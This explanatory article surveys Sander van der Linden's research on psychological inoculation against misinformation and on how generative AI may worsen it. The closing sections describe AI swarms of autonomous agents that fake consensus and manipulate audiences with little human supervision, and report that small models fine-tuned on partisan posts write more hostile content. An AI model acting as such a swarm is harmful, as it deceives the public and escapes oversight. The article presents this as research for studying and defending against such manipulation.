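# Sander van der Linden on AI-generated misinformation, persuasion and psychological inoculation

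## Who is Sander van der Linden, and what is psychological inoculation?

Sander van der Linden (born 1986) is a Dutch social psychologist at the University of Cambridge. He studies why people believe misinformation, meaning false or misleading content regardless of intent, and what might help them resist it. His best-known proposal is psychological inoculation, which involves warning people that someone may try to manipulate them and showing them a weakened example of the manipulation with a refutation. This should help them resist the full-strength version later. He also warns that generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, makes misinformation cheaper to produce, more convincing and easier to aim at particular people.

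Van der Linden took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2014 with a thesis on what shapes people's perception of climate risk. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton, where he directed a laboratory on social and environmental decision-making, and moved in 2016 to Cambridge, where he runs the Social Decision-Making Lab. His climate research influenced his later work. With colleagues at Yale and elsewhere, he had developed the "gateway belief model", according to which people's impression of how far experts agree shapes what they believe. If that is right, people can weaken belief in climate change by making the experts look divided, so an accurate impression of expert agreement needs protection.

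### McGuire's vaccine

The protection van der Linden settled on was half a century old. After the Korean War about twenty American prisoners and one Briton chose to stay in communist China, and many Americans concluded that the Chinese had brainwashed them. As van der Linden tells it in The Ink's *A vaccine for disinformation*, the official remedy was to teach soldiers more facts about the merits of America and of capitalism. The psychologist William McGuire thought this was a mistake. He proposed to give people a mild version of the attack they might face and to refute it for them in advance. (Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2021), in *Inoculation Theory and Misinformation*, place the scare in the Vietnam War, which fits poorly with McGuire's first papers, from 1961.)

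Psychological inoculation was modeled on the medical vaccine, which contains enough of a virus to trigger the production of antibodies but too little to overwhelm the body. An inoculating message has two parts. Forewarning tells people that an attack on their belief is coming, which motivates them to defend it. Refutation in advance then presents the hostile argument and explains why it fails, which gives them counterarguments to use. The two parts need not contribute equally, and several later experiments found that a general warning does some good by itself.

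McGuire tested the idea on "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely held that people rarely have to argue for them, such as the belief that brushing one's teeth is good. He summed up the results in a 1970 magazine article, "A Vaccine for Brainwash", which is mentioned in Gavi's *Book Review* of van der Linden's later book. After that, according to Boston Review, the theory gradually faded from public and scientific attention. Some communication researchers kept testing it in health and political campaigns, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation messages generally work. But McGuire's truisms were beliefs that people already held, whereas many people have already encountered falsehoods about climate change or vaccines, and some believe them.

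### The climate experiment of 2017

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues applied inoculation theory to a subject on which Americans were already divided. They first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about six common contrarian statements. The most familiar and most persuasive was that scientists do not agree on human-caused climate change. So they copied their attack message from the Oregon Petition, a real text that its organisers claim more than 31,000 scientists have signed, and removed the name of its source.

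The main experiment had 2,167 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, read the material assigned to their group, and then estimated again. To disguise the purpose, the researchers told them that the topic was one of twenty drawn at random. Some groups saw a pie chart showing that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.

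| What the group saw | Participants | Change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle (control) | 360 | +0.4 |
| Pie chart | 338 | +19.7 |
| Petition | 392 | −9.0 |
| Pie chart, then petition | 352 | −0.5 |
| Pie chart, general inoculation, then petition | 363 | +6.5 |
| Pie chart, general and detailed inoculation, then petition | 362 | +12.7 |

The general inoculation warned that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to suggest disagreement, and restated that there is virtually none. The detailed version rebutted the petition itself, explaining that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Without inoculation, the petition cancelled the entire effect of the pie chart. The general message preserved about a third of that effect and the detailed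 one about two thirds.

A common worry was that such messages would backfire with Republicans. Those who saw the chart and then the petition lowered their estimates by 8 points, whereas those who also got the detailed inoculation raised theirs by nearly 11. But the 390 Republicans were spread over six groups, so each average is based on about 65 people.

This first test was encouraging but narrower than the word "inoculate" suggests. Both inoculation messages repeated the pie chart's message that scientists agree, which may explain some of their advantage. No group received an inoculation without the chart. People changed a factual estimate and how certain they were about it, but their other beliefs about climate change barely shifted. Because they gave the second estimate in the same session, van der Linden and colleagues could not tell how fast the protection wears off.

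The average participant started at around 72%, well below the true figure, so the messages had to correct people's impression as well as protect it from misinformation. In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) compare this use to "therapeutic" vaccines, which doctors give to patients who already have the disease. Using inoculation this way stretches McGuire's idea a good deal. If someone already believes a falsehood, refuting it before they next encounter it also corrects their existing belief, which blurs the line between prebunking (countering a falsehood before people meet it) and debunking (correcting it afterwards).

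### From claims to techniques

The 2017 messages were issue-based inoculation, which refutes one claim in advance. Knowing that Darwin could not have signed the Oregon Petition doesn't help people recognise the next hoax, and nobody can write such a message for every falsehood on the internet. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation that many claims share. Van der Linden was not alone in making this shift. In the same year, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested explanations of misleading argument techniques, also on climate change. The psychologist Jon Roozenbeek, van der Linden's closest collaborator on the technique-based approach, described the shift in the University of Cambridge's *Fake news vaccine works* as a move "from ideas to tactics".

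Inoculation can also be passive, where people read or watch a ready-made refutation, or active, where they come up with the counterarguments themselves. McGuire had guessed that active inoculation would work better because it takes more thought. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues acknowledge in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) that researchers have seldom compared the two directly.

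Van der Linden and Roozenbeek settled on six techniques, whose initials spell DEPICT:

- **Discrediting:** deflecting criticism by attacking the critic or flatly denying the charge.
- **Emotion:** playing on fear, anger or empathy to win attention.
- **Polarisation:** driving groups further apart, often by inflating a real grievance.
- **Impersonation:** posing as a real person or organisation, or as a news outlet without a newsroom's standards.
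- **Conspiracy:** blaming events on a small, secret group with bad intentions.
- **Trolling:** baiting people into an emotional reaction, with help from the other five.

All six techniques appear in *Bad News*, a free browser game that the Cambridge researchers made with DROG, a Dutch organisation that works against disinformation. A round takes about fifteen minutes. The player acts as a fake news producer who tries to gain followers without losing credibility. Each technique has its own level, with a badge at the end.

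DROG's *Information Sheet* (2018), written for teachers, describes the impersonation level. The player starts by posting an angry tweet on any subject and picks up a few followers, then chooses one of three accounts to fake: Donald Trump, the US Geological Survey's earthquake alerts, or the children's channel Nickelodeon. The Week's *Now, you can become a fake news tycoon in this browser game* (2018) quotes the announcement made by a player who picks Trump: "I have decided to declare war on North Korea". The player gains 25 imaginary followers, and two users reply in alarm. The player learns only after these replies that the account belonged to "Donald J Turnp", a detail that Digital Trends pointed out. The player then founds a news site and chooses its name and slogan. Two interns at Coda Story, who played the game for an article, called their site "HONEST TRUTH ONLINE".

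The misspelt name is the weakened dose. The trick is real, but the example is absurd, nobody outside the game can fall for it, and the player learns how the trick works a moment after using it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (2020) describes the active ingredients as warnings about fake news combined with exposure to weakened techniques. The first part matches McGuire's scheme fairly well, and the second matches more loosely because the player gets an explanation of how the deception worked, not a refutation of the claim about North Korea.

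Other levels push the player harder. On the emotion level, players who choose to talk about the science get a negative response. On the polarisation level, players can buy 4,000 automated followers, and the game ends if they repeatedly refuse. This is a form of active inoculation, but players choose among prepared options and practise the attack, whereas McGuire had in mind people composing their own arguments. In the first evaluation, players rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game than before it.

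### *Foolproof* and the comparison with a virus

In *Foolproof* (2023), van der Linden makes his full case to general readers that preventing people from believing falsehoods is better than correcting them afterward. He first explains that people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, even when they know better (the "illusory truth effect"), and that they continue to rely on a falsehood after accepting its correction (the "continued influence effect"). He then describes how falsehoods spread through social networks faster than fact-checkers can respond.

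The comparison between misinformation and a virus is central to van der Linden's account, and he means it literally. Researchers apply epidemiological models to the spread of rumours. The simplest model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered groups, and new infections depend on contact between the first two. A vaccine shrinks the susceptible group. If that group becomes small enough, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies down. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), van der Linden acknowledged that the models sometimes need extra parameters for misinformation, "but the main point is that it's literal."

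He makes a looser claim about individual belief. In *If misinformation does behave like a virus* (Robson, 2023), he speaks of "analogies" to the way viruses take over a host cell. He says some people become so consumed by a conspiracy theory that it distorts their memory and perception, and they begin to reproduce it. Scholarly critics doubt that the comparison fits how people form beliefs. The practical proposal doesn't depend on the comparison, since a warning and a refutation might help whether or not beliefs resemble infections.

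In the book, van der Linden says he thinks outright fabrications are a small part of the problem, and that news built around a grain of truth is the larger part. His standard example is a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Every word was accurate, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine was the cause, and millions of people shared the story. A fact-checker would have little to correct, but someone trained to notice manipulation might hesitate. However, this definition makes it harder to say what counts as misinformation, because reputable outlets use emotive and suggestive headlines too.

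Van der Linden has also co-written much of the field's reference literature. He co-wrote *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a practical guide to corrections with more than twenty authors. He wrote a 2022 review in *Nature Medicine*, published *The Psychology of Misinformation* with Roozenbeek in 2024, and contributed to an expert "toolbox" of interventions aimed at individuals. He is also first author of the American Psychological Association's consensus statement on health misinformation, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025. The statement recommends prebunking as the first line of defence and also endorses frequent debunking.

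### Partners and the charge of censorship

Van der Linden has worked with governments, international organisations and technology companies. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Bad News Game* page lists the UK Foreign Office, which helped make the game available in 15 languages, and the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the UN, which worked on *GoViral!*, a game about COVID-19 misinformation. Google's Jigsaw unit collaborated on inoculation videos. The page also lists Facebook, WhatsApp and, for the games *Harmony Square* and *Cat Park*, the US State Department.

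Technology companies have a reason to like inoculation, because it requires effort from users but no change to the platforms' business. Van der Linden and colleagues concede in the consensus statement that system-level measures, such as changes to recommendation algorithms, could be more effective, and they urge policymakers to demand data from the companies.

In the United States, Republican politicians have said that government work against misinformation amounts to censorship. The State Department took part in *Harmony Square* through its Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign propaganda. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the center's successor and accused it of censoring Americans. His accusation covered the office's work as a whole, of which the browser game was a very small part.

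Van der Linden's published work does not answer Rubio by name, but it suggests a reply. The consensus statement favours measures aimed at individuals partly because they have "fewer potential ramifications for freedom of expression" than legislation or other system-wide measures, and it notes that people have to opt in to prebunking. In their 2021 report, Roozenbeek and van der Linden add that teaching people to spot manipulation techniques avoids the question of what counts as fact, and so may seem less biased than a fact-check. DROG's founder, Ruurd Oosterwoud, was blunter, telling Coda Story that "we do not want to teach you what is true and what is false".

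This is a strong answer to the charge of censorship, since a game doesn't delete posts or silence anyone. It is weaker against the suspicion of bias, because somebody still has to choose the examples. The makers of *Bad News* tried to vary theirs by letting players stoke panic about genetically modified crops or call climate change a hoax, and polarise an audience to the left or to the right. But the method can be used to defend false claims as well as true ones. Troy Jollimore pointed out in his *Washington Post* review of *Foolproof* that bad actors can inoculate people too. A politician who warns supporters that the press is about to smear him, and gives them reasons to reject the story, is using McGuire's method whether or not the story is true.

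## Does inoculation work, and for how long?

People who play *Bad News* or watch an inoculation video usually judge manipulative posts more harshly afterwards. Both advocates and sceptics of the method have found this. They disagree about whether people also get better at telling bad information from good or just grow more suspicious of everything, and about how long either change lasts.

### The games

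The first large test took place inside *Bad News*. Players could choose to rate five posts before and after the game, on a scale from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). The researchers had invented three of the posts and taken the other two from real news. About 14,000 players took part, according to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023). Their ratings of the invented posts fell by 0.3 standard deviations or more, while their ratings of the real ones hardly changed. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's *d*, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The test had no comparison group, though, and everyone had chosen both to play and to rate the posts.

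In 2020, Basol and colleagues added a comparison group by having 198 people play either *Bad News* or Tetris. The *Bad News* players again trusted false posts less afterwards. Participants also rated true posts, but the published paper left those ratings out. Basol and colleagues did report ratings of true posts when they tested *Go Viral!*, the COVID-19 game. In the randomised experiment, its players also saw true posts as more manipulative after playing. A week later that side effect had gone, but the players were still more suspicious of false posts.

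### The videos

A game needs several minutes of willing attention, whereas a video can reach people as an advertisement. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues worked with Google's Jigsaw unit to make five videos, each about a minute and a half long. The videos covered emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Their weakened examples are harmless and meant to be funny, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

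In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, participants watched an inoculation video or an unrelated one and then judged ten made-up posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative or a neutral version on the same subject. The videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques by *d* = 0.28 to 0.68. The gains were smaller when people judged how trustworthy the posts were (0.10 to 0.44) or said what they would share (0.10 to 0.34), and some were too small to distinguish from chance.

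The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within 24 hours, YouTube asked some of the viewers which technique, if any, a single headline contained, and asked a matched group who had not seen the advertisement the same question. Across 22,632 answers, the viewers were correct more often by *h* = 0.09, where *h* measures the gap between two percentages. This was just below 0.10, which Roozenbeek and colleagues had said beforehand was the smallest effect they would consider interesting. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gain at about 5 to 10%. That is presumably a relative gain, because an *h* of 0.09 cannot exceed about 4.5 percentage points.

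In the largest campaign so far, Google and the non-profit Moonshot showed three new videos to more than 120 million YouTube users before the European elections of June 2024. The average improvement in YouTube's own surveys was 1.53%. A few months later, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026). The control group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's career.

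People who saw a 50-second video became slightly better at rating manipulative items as more manipulative than neutral ones (*d* = 0.08 to 0.12). With an effect of that size, about 53 to 55% of trained viewers would score above the average untrained person, compared with 50% if the video had no effect. Of the three 20-second versions, only the one on discrediting produced a detectable gain on this measure. Biddlestone and colleagues also analysed the countries separately and found an improvement in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland but not in the other seven. Advertisements are cheap enough that a tiny effect might still be worthwhile across 120 million people, but 0.08 is far below the best laboratory result of 0.68.

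### The Instagram study

In a field study on Instagram in February 2025, van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video's weakened dose of misinformation was an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, users saw another headline with a poll on whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 respondents who had been shown the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the 403 controls. The difference was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 28).

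When the researchers polled both groups again five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%. Treated users were also about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more, though only 0.31% of views led to a click.

These numbers are far better than YouTube's, and the design probably explains part of the difference. Instagram allows one question with two options, so guessing should give 50%. The controls did worse than that, which suggests something about the labels or the headline made them more likely to choose "false dilemma". The treated group scored only ten points above chance. Fewer than 1% of the users polled in either group responded.

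The two groups also differed in more than whether they had seen the video. Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment, so the researchers assigned people by birth month, using those born in April, July and October as controls. That method is a reasonable substitute by itself, but the researchers then counted people as treated only if they had watched at least half of the video, which just 12% of those reached had done. The comparison is therefore between people who chose to keep watching a clip about manipulation and young Instagram users in general. The first group may have been better at the quiz before seeing the video. Van der Linden and colleagues, whose study Jigsaw paid for, acknowledge this self-selection and also that Instagram's algorithm steers advertisements towards people likely to respond.

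### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments provide little evidence about how long inoculation lasts. In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effect immediately after the treatment.

In an early attempt to follow people for longer, Maertens and colleagues found in one experiment that *Bad News* players still rated false headlines as less reliable 13 weeks after the game. But the players had taken the same test several times in between, and each test may have served as practice. A second group took no test between the first day and the ninth week, and by then the effect had become negligible.

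In 2025 Maertens, van der Linden and others published a larger set of experiments in *Nature Communications* on why the effect fades and what slows the decline. According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, the effects decayed exponentially, dropping most steeply in the first days. The best predictor of lasting resistance was how much people remembered of the original lesson. Motivation mattered too, partly because motivated people learned more to begin with. Boosters, short follow-ups meant to refresh people's memory of the lesson, prolonged the protection. One video still had a measurable effect after 30 days without a booster, and a 30-second version worked as well as one of nearly two minutes.

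However, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, cite an experiment in which the effect of the emotional-language video decayed within 48 hours.

If the effect drops fastest in the first days, the Instagram gap of 21 points in February should have shrunk by July, but it was 22 points. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single technique is easy to remember, and that more motivated users may have answered the second poll. They also can't tell whether the same people answered both polls. A simpler possibility is that much of the gap reflects existing differences between people who watched the video and people who didn't, which need not fade.

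### Better judgement or more suspicion?

An experiment that reports only how people rate false posts can't show whether they got better at spotting falsehoods or just flagged more posts of every kind. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, separates these two effects. Discrimination is the ability to tell reliable items from unreliable ones, and response bias is a general readiness to call items false.

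Suppose people flag 60% of false items (hits) and 20% of true items (false alarms) before training. A common measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.09. After training, the same people flag 80% of the false items. What that means depends on the true ones:

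| | False items flagged | True items flagged | d′ | Correct overall* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 70% |
| After, more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 70% |
| After, better at discriminating | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 80% |

*With equal numbers of true and false items.

A researcher who looked only at the false items would report the same success in both cases.

The formula assumes that people's impressions of true and false items form two normal distributions of equal width. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided that assumption when they reanalysed five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They treated each point on the seven-point scale as a possible cut-off, plotted the two rates at every cut-off and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect discrimination. In the randomised *Bad News* experiment of 2020, the players'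 area rose from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could be due to chance, while their response bias shifted clearly towards "false". Most of the other *Bad News* data looked similar.

The exceptions were the large survey inside *Bad News*, where discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91 but there was no control group, and the *Go Viral!* experiment, where it rose from 0.86 to 0.89 but the Tetris players improved nearly as much. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Their table leaves a little room for doubt, because discrimination rose in seven of the eight groups that played a game, usually by 0.01 to 0.03, and stayed level in the other. In the five control groups, the change ranged from −0.01 to +0.02. Several experiments had fewer than 100 players and only three true items, so they could easily have missed a small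 gain.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles from 40 countries and found that people already lean towards doubt, as they are better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. Making them more suspicious could therefore do harm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that rejecting a truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood, and compare refusing a working vaccine with believing that 5G masts cause COVID-19.

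Four teams then repeated the Basol experiment, and *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reports that the game shifted response bias and had "little if any effect" on discrimination. In India, one research group had found a gain in discernment and another had found none. Researchers at Southampton tested the game with Indian headlines in *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) and found no evidence of better discrimination. Hoes and colleagues (2024) also found more scepticism after interventions against misinformation. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, counts their paper as independent confirmation, but their paper concerns prominent interventions such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, so it bears on inoculation only indirectly.

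Van der Linden's side replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which applied the critics' method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither increased response bias. The improvement in discrimination is compatible with the 2023 table, because pooling can reveal an effect too small to show up in single experiments. The lack of increased response bias is harder to reconcile with the table, because the shift towards answering "false" was large and repeated in the *Bad News* data.

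Stafford says the reply moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, and he praises its open data and code. He is still hesitant because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as made-up posts with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them doesn't remove it, so he would not give them 33 times the weight of one contrary study.

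A separate preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combines individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, which shows how much the result depends on which experiments are included. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling true items from false ones. Paying people for correct answers did improve that ability, which suggests that some mistakes come from a lack of effort.

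The European video study contains evidence for both sides. When participants rated how manipulative the items were, the videos raised their ratings of manipulative items and didn't change their ratings of neutral ones, which is the pattern van der Linden would hope for. But when Biddlestone and colleagues asked participants to name the technique, all six videos made them less likely to answer "None of the above" for neutral items. The researchers suspect that two decoy answers in each question confused participants.

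They nevertheless report gains in "technique discernment" of up to *d* = 0.38, the largest effects in the paper. This score is the percentage of correct answers on manipulative items minus the percentage on neutral ones, so doing worse on neutral items raises it. In the example above, people start with 60% right on false items and 80% right on true ones, a score of −20. Growing more suspicious raises their score to +20, while real improvement raises it only to 0. The ratings are the better evidence, and their effects are around 0.1.

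### From judging posts to sharing them

Even if inoculation improves people's judgement, it may not change what they do online. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this with Twitter/X advertisements aimed at 967,640 accounts that followed users whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation. Half were assigned to see a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and half a control video. The researchers expected the first group to post and retweet less angry or fearful material and fewer links to unreliable sites, but they found no meaningful change. In the first of the two campaigns, about 0.47% of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites.

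This is weak evidence that the video does nothing, because few of the targets saw it. For privacy reasons, Twitter/X showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the listed users and filled the rest of the audience with others. About a quarter of that 30% watched the video, or roughly 7.5% of the sample, and the researchers couldn't tell who they were. If the video had cut the sharing of unreliable links by 10% among those who watched it, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 1%. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore decline to call the result a true null.

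They also give reasons to expect little change even in a perfect test. Few people share misinformation. Many of those who do share it for partisan reasons or out of habit, and learning to spot manipulation gives them no reason to stop. The rest would have to watch the video properly and then see a misleading post before the effect wears off.

Accuracy nudges, the main rival to inoculation among light-touch remedies, face similar problems. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people often share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy, so a brief prompt to consider it should help. In their 2022 video paper, Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts led Twitter users to share more from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, but note that partisanship affects how well some interventions of this kind work.

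The Twitter/X paper is more critical. It says the effects of one-off accuracy prompts last between a few seconds and an hour, while those of inoculation games can last days or weeks. Roozenbeek and colleagues also object that field researchers, including some who test accuracy prompts, choose the time window for their analysis arbitrarily. To show the risk, they analysed their own noisy data over several windows with two statistical methods, and got significant effects that contradicted each other. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to an inoculation study that stops measuring after a day.

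In 2024, Pennycook, Rand and others, including van der Linden's frequent co-authors Stephan Lewandowsky and Beth Goldberg, tested inoculation and accuracy prompts. The two together improved people's ability to tell true from false, but neither did so alone. Van der Linden and colleagues cite this as encouraging and mention only the combination. It matters as much that neither worked alone, because most of the video experiments test whether people can spot a technique. Frightening language can appear in true stories and be absent from false ones, so someone who has learned to notice fearmongering may still need a reminder to ask whether the story is true.

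## Why does van der Linden think generative AI makes misinformation worse, and is that right?

If inoculation changes people's judgement as little as the European videos did, the amount of manipulation they will face matters. Van der Linden expects generative AI to increase it considerably. He and his co-authors claim that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, more believable and easier to tailor to a particular audience, and that it lets a few people fake the agreement of many. Falsehoods have certainly become cheaper to produce, and machine-written ones can be as believable as those written by people. The evidence that tailoring makes them more effective is weak, and faked agreement on the scale he fears is still a prediction.

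*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) makes these claims most fully. Van der Linden signed this policy article, published in *Science* in January 2026, with 21 others. They write that AI can "inexpensively create falsehoods" that people rate as more human-like than those humans write, and that AI agents can "tailor misleading information" to each community. They also warn of swarms "engineering a synthetic consensus". Speaking for himself in December 2025, van der Linden called understanding the cost of online manipulation "the first step to dismantling the business model behind misinformation".

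### Headlines from an old model

Van der Linden's group learned how easily a language model could produce misinformation when they needed false headlines for a test. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) set out to create a standard set of true and false headlines, because every research team was making up its own. They took the true ones from outlets such as Reuters and the Pew Research Center. They generated the false ones with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. They gave it examples from five existing questionnaires, including several on conspiracy beliefs, and it produced thousands of headlines. Maertens called this "eye-opening and alarming" in the University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*.

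People then filtered the results heavily. The team removed duplicates and irrelevant items, leaving 413 true and false headlines. A committee of misinformation researchers sorted these without knowing the answers, and the team kept the 289 that at least three quarters of the committee classified correctly. Three people cut the list to 100, and the team used answers from 409 Americans to choose the ten true and ten false headlines that best separated good judges from poor ones. The test also gives separate scores for excessive distrust and excessive gullibility.

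In April 2023, 1,516 American adults took a lightly edited version of the test through YouGov and judged 13 of the 20 headlines correctly on average. About 46% thought "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals" was a real headline. Younger adults did worse than older ones, and people who spent nine or more hours a day online for fun did worse than those who spent two or fewer.

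This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds. In the same poll, 39% of people rejected a genuine Pew headline about attitudes to the European Union, so many of them were guessing. The stock-price headline names no official or scandal, and anyone who distrusts the government might find it plausible. Maertens and colleagues also didn't compare GPT-2's headlines with false ones written by people. They did show that even a weak model could produce headlines almost for free, though people still had to pick out the good ones, which takes much less work with current models.

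### "We are" and "They are"

AI can produce headlines easily, but they still have to spread, and van der Linden's earlier work suggests which ones will. In 2021 Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts from American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing political side was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that someone would share the post. One reason may be that people share partly to please their own side, and an attack on the other side does that well whether or not it is true. In experiments that Rathje, van der Linden and others published in 2023, paying people to judge headlines accurately made their judgments more accurate and less partisan, while asking them to pick headlines their political allies would like made their judgments less accurate.

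Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked whether language models have picked up the same habit. They tested 77 models, most of them now obsolete, among them GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Each model wrote at least 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". A separate program labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then calculated two odds ratios, adjusted for the length of the sentences and the variety of their vocabulary:

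in-group solidarity = odds that a "We are" sentence is positive ÷ odds that a "They are" sentence is positive

out-group hostility = odds that a "They are" sentence is negative ÷ odds that a "We are" sentence is negative

A value of 1 means no bias. Other values are easy to misread because they compare odds, not percentages. If 30% of "They are" sentences are positive, a solidarity value of 1.93 means that about 45% of "We are" sentences are positive.

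| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models given only the opening words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Models in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in those conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

The models were roughly as biased as the web text they had learned from, though those that developers had tuned with human feedback were usually less so. Bias rose markedly when Hu and colleagues trained some of the older models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. They then repeated this training with the smallest GPT-2, after removing some sentences from the tweets. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences and half of the negative "they" sentences made little difference, but removing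 all of both returned the bias to about its original level, or lower.

Part of the gap may have little to do with hostility. Companies often praise themselves online, and one of GPT-2's positive sentences introduced "a group of talented young people". The word "they" can refer to anyone, or to things. Hu and colleagues also did not test whether reading such sentences makes people more hostile. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports a similar bias in Chinese-language models, and finds that tuning models to follow instructions often narrows the gap in sentiment but has less effect on toxic language. The training result matters most for the argument about misinformation, because it means anyone with a small free model and an archive of partisan posts can train the model to write the sort of thing people like to share.

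### The price of a fake account

A propagandist also needs accounts to post from. Most platforms make new users enter a code sent by text message. Grey-market sellers get round this by running "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and passing on the codes for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which van der Linden co-wrote, introduced an index of daily prices for these codes, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

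According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Codes for a thousand British accounts would therefore cost about $100. Some would fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one big seller and over 90% of the time with codes from another.

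They also looked at the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but Facebook and Instagram showed no such pattern. The researchers think this is because the messaging apps display a phone number, so a foreign operator has to buy local ones, whereas on Facebook the operator can discuss an American election from an account registered in Russia without revealing where it was registered. This makes sense, but the price data don't identify the buyers.

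This helps to show where AI would save money, though none of it measures the use of AI. An earlier study by the index's lead author, Anton Dek, found that ten euros bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. A comment therefore cost 450 times as much as a view, presumably in part because of the labour of writing it. A language model removes that labour but not the need for a phone number, which is why the Cambridge team favours tighter rules on SIM cards. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms.

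### AI swarms

Cheap writing, cheap accounts and software that can plan combine to produce what Schroeder and colleagues call a malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need very little human supervision, and can work across platforms. Schroeder's co-authors include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, van der Linden's rivals over accuracy prompts, as well as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa.

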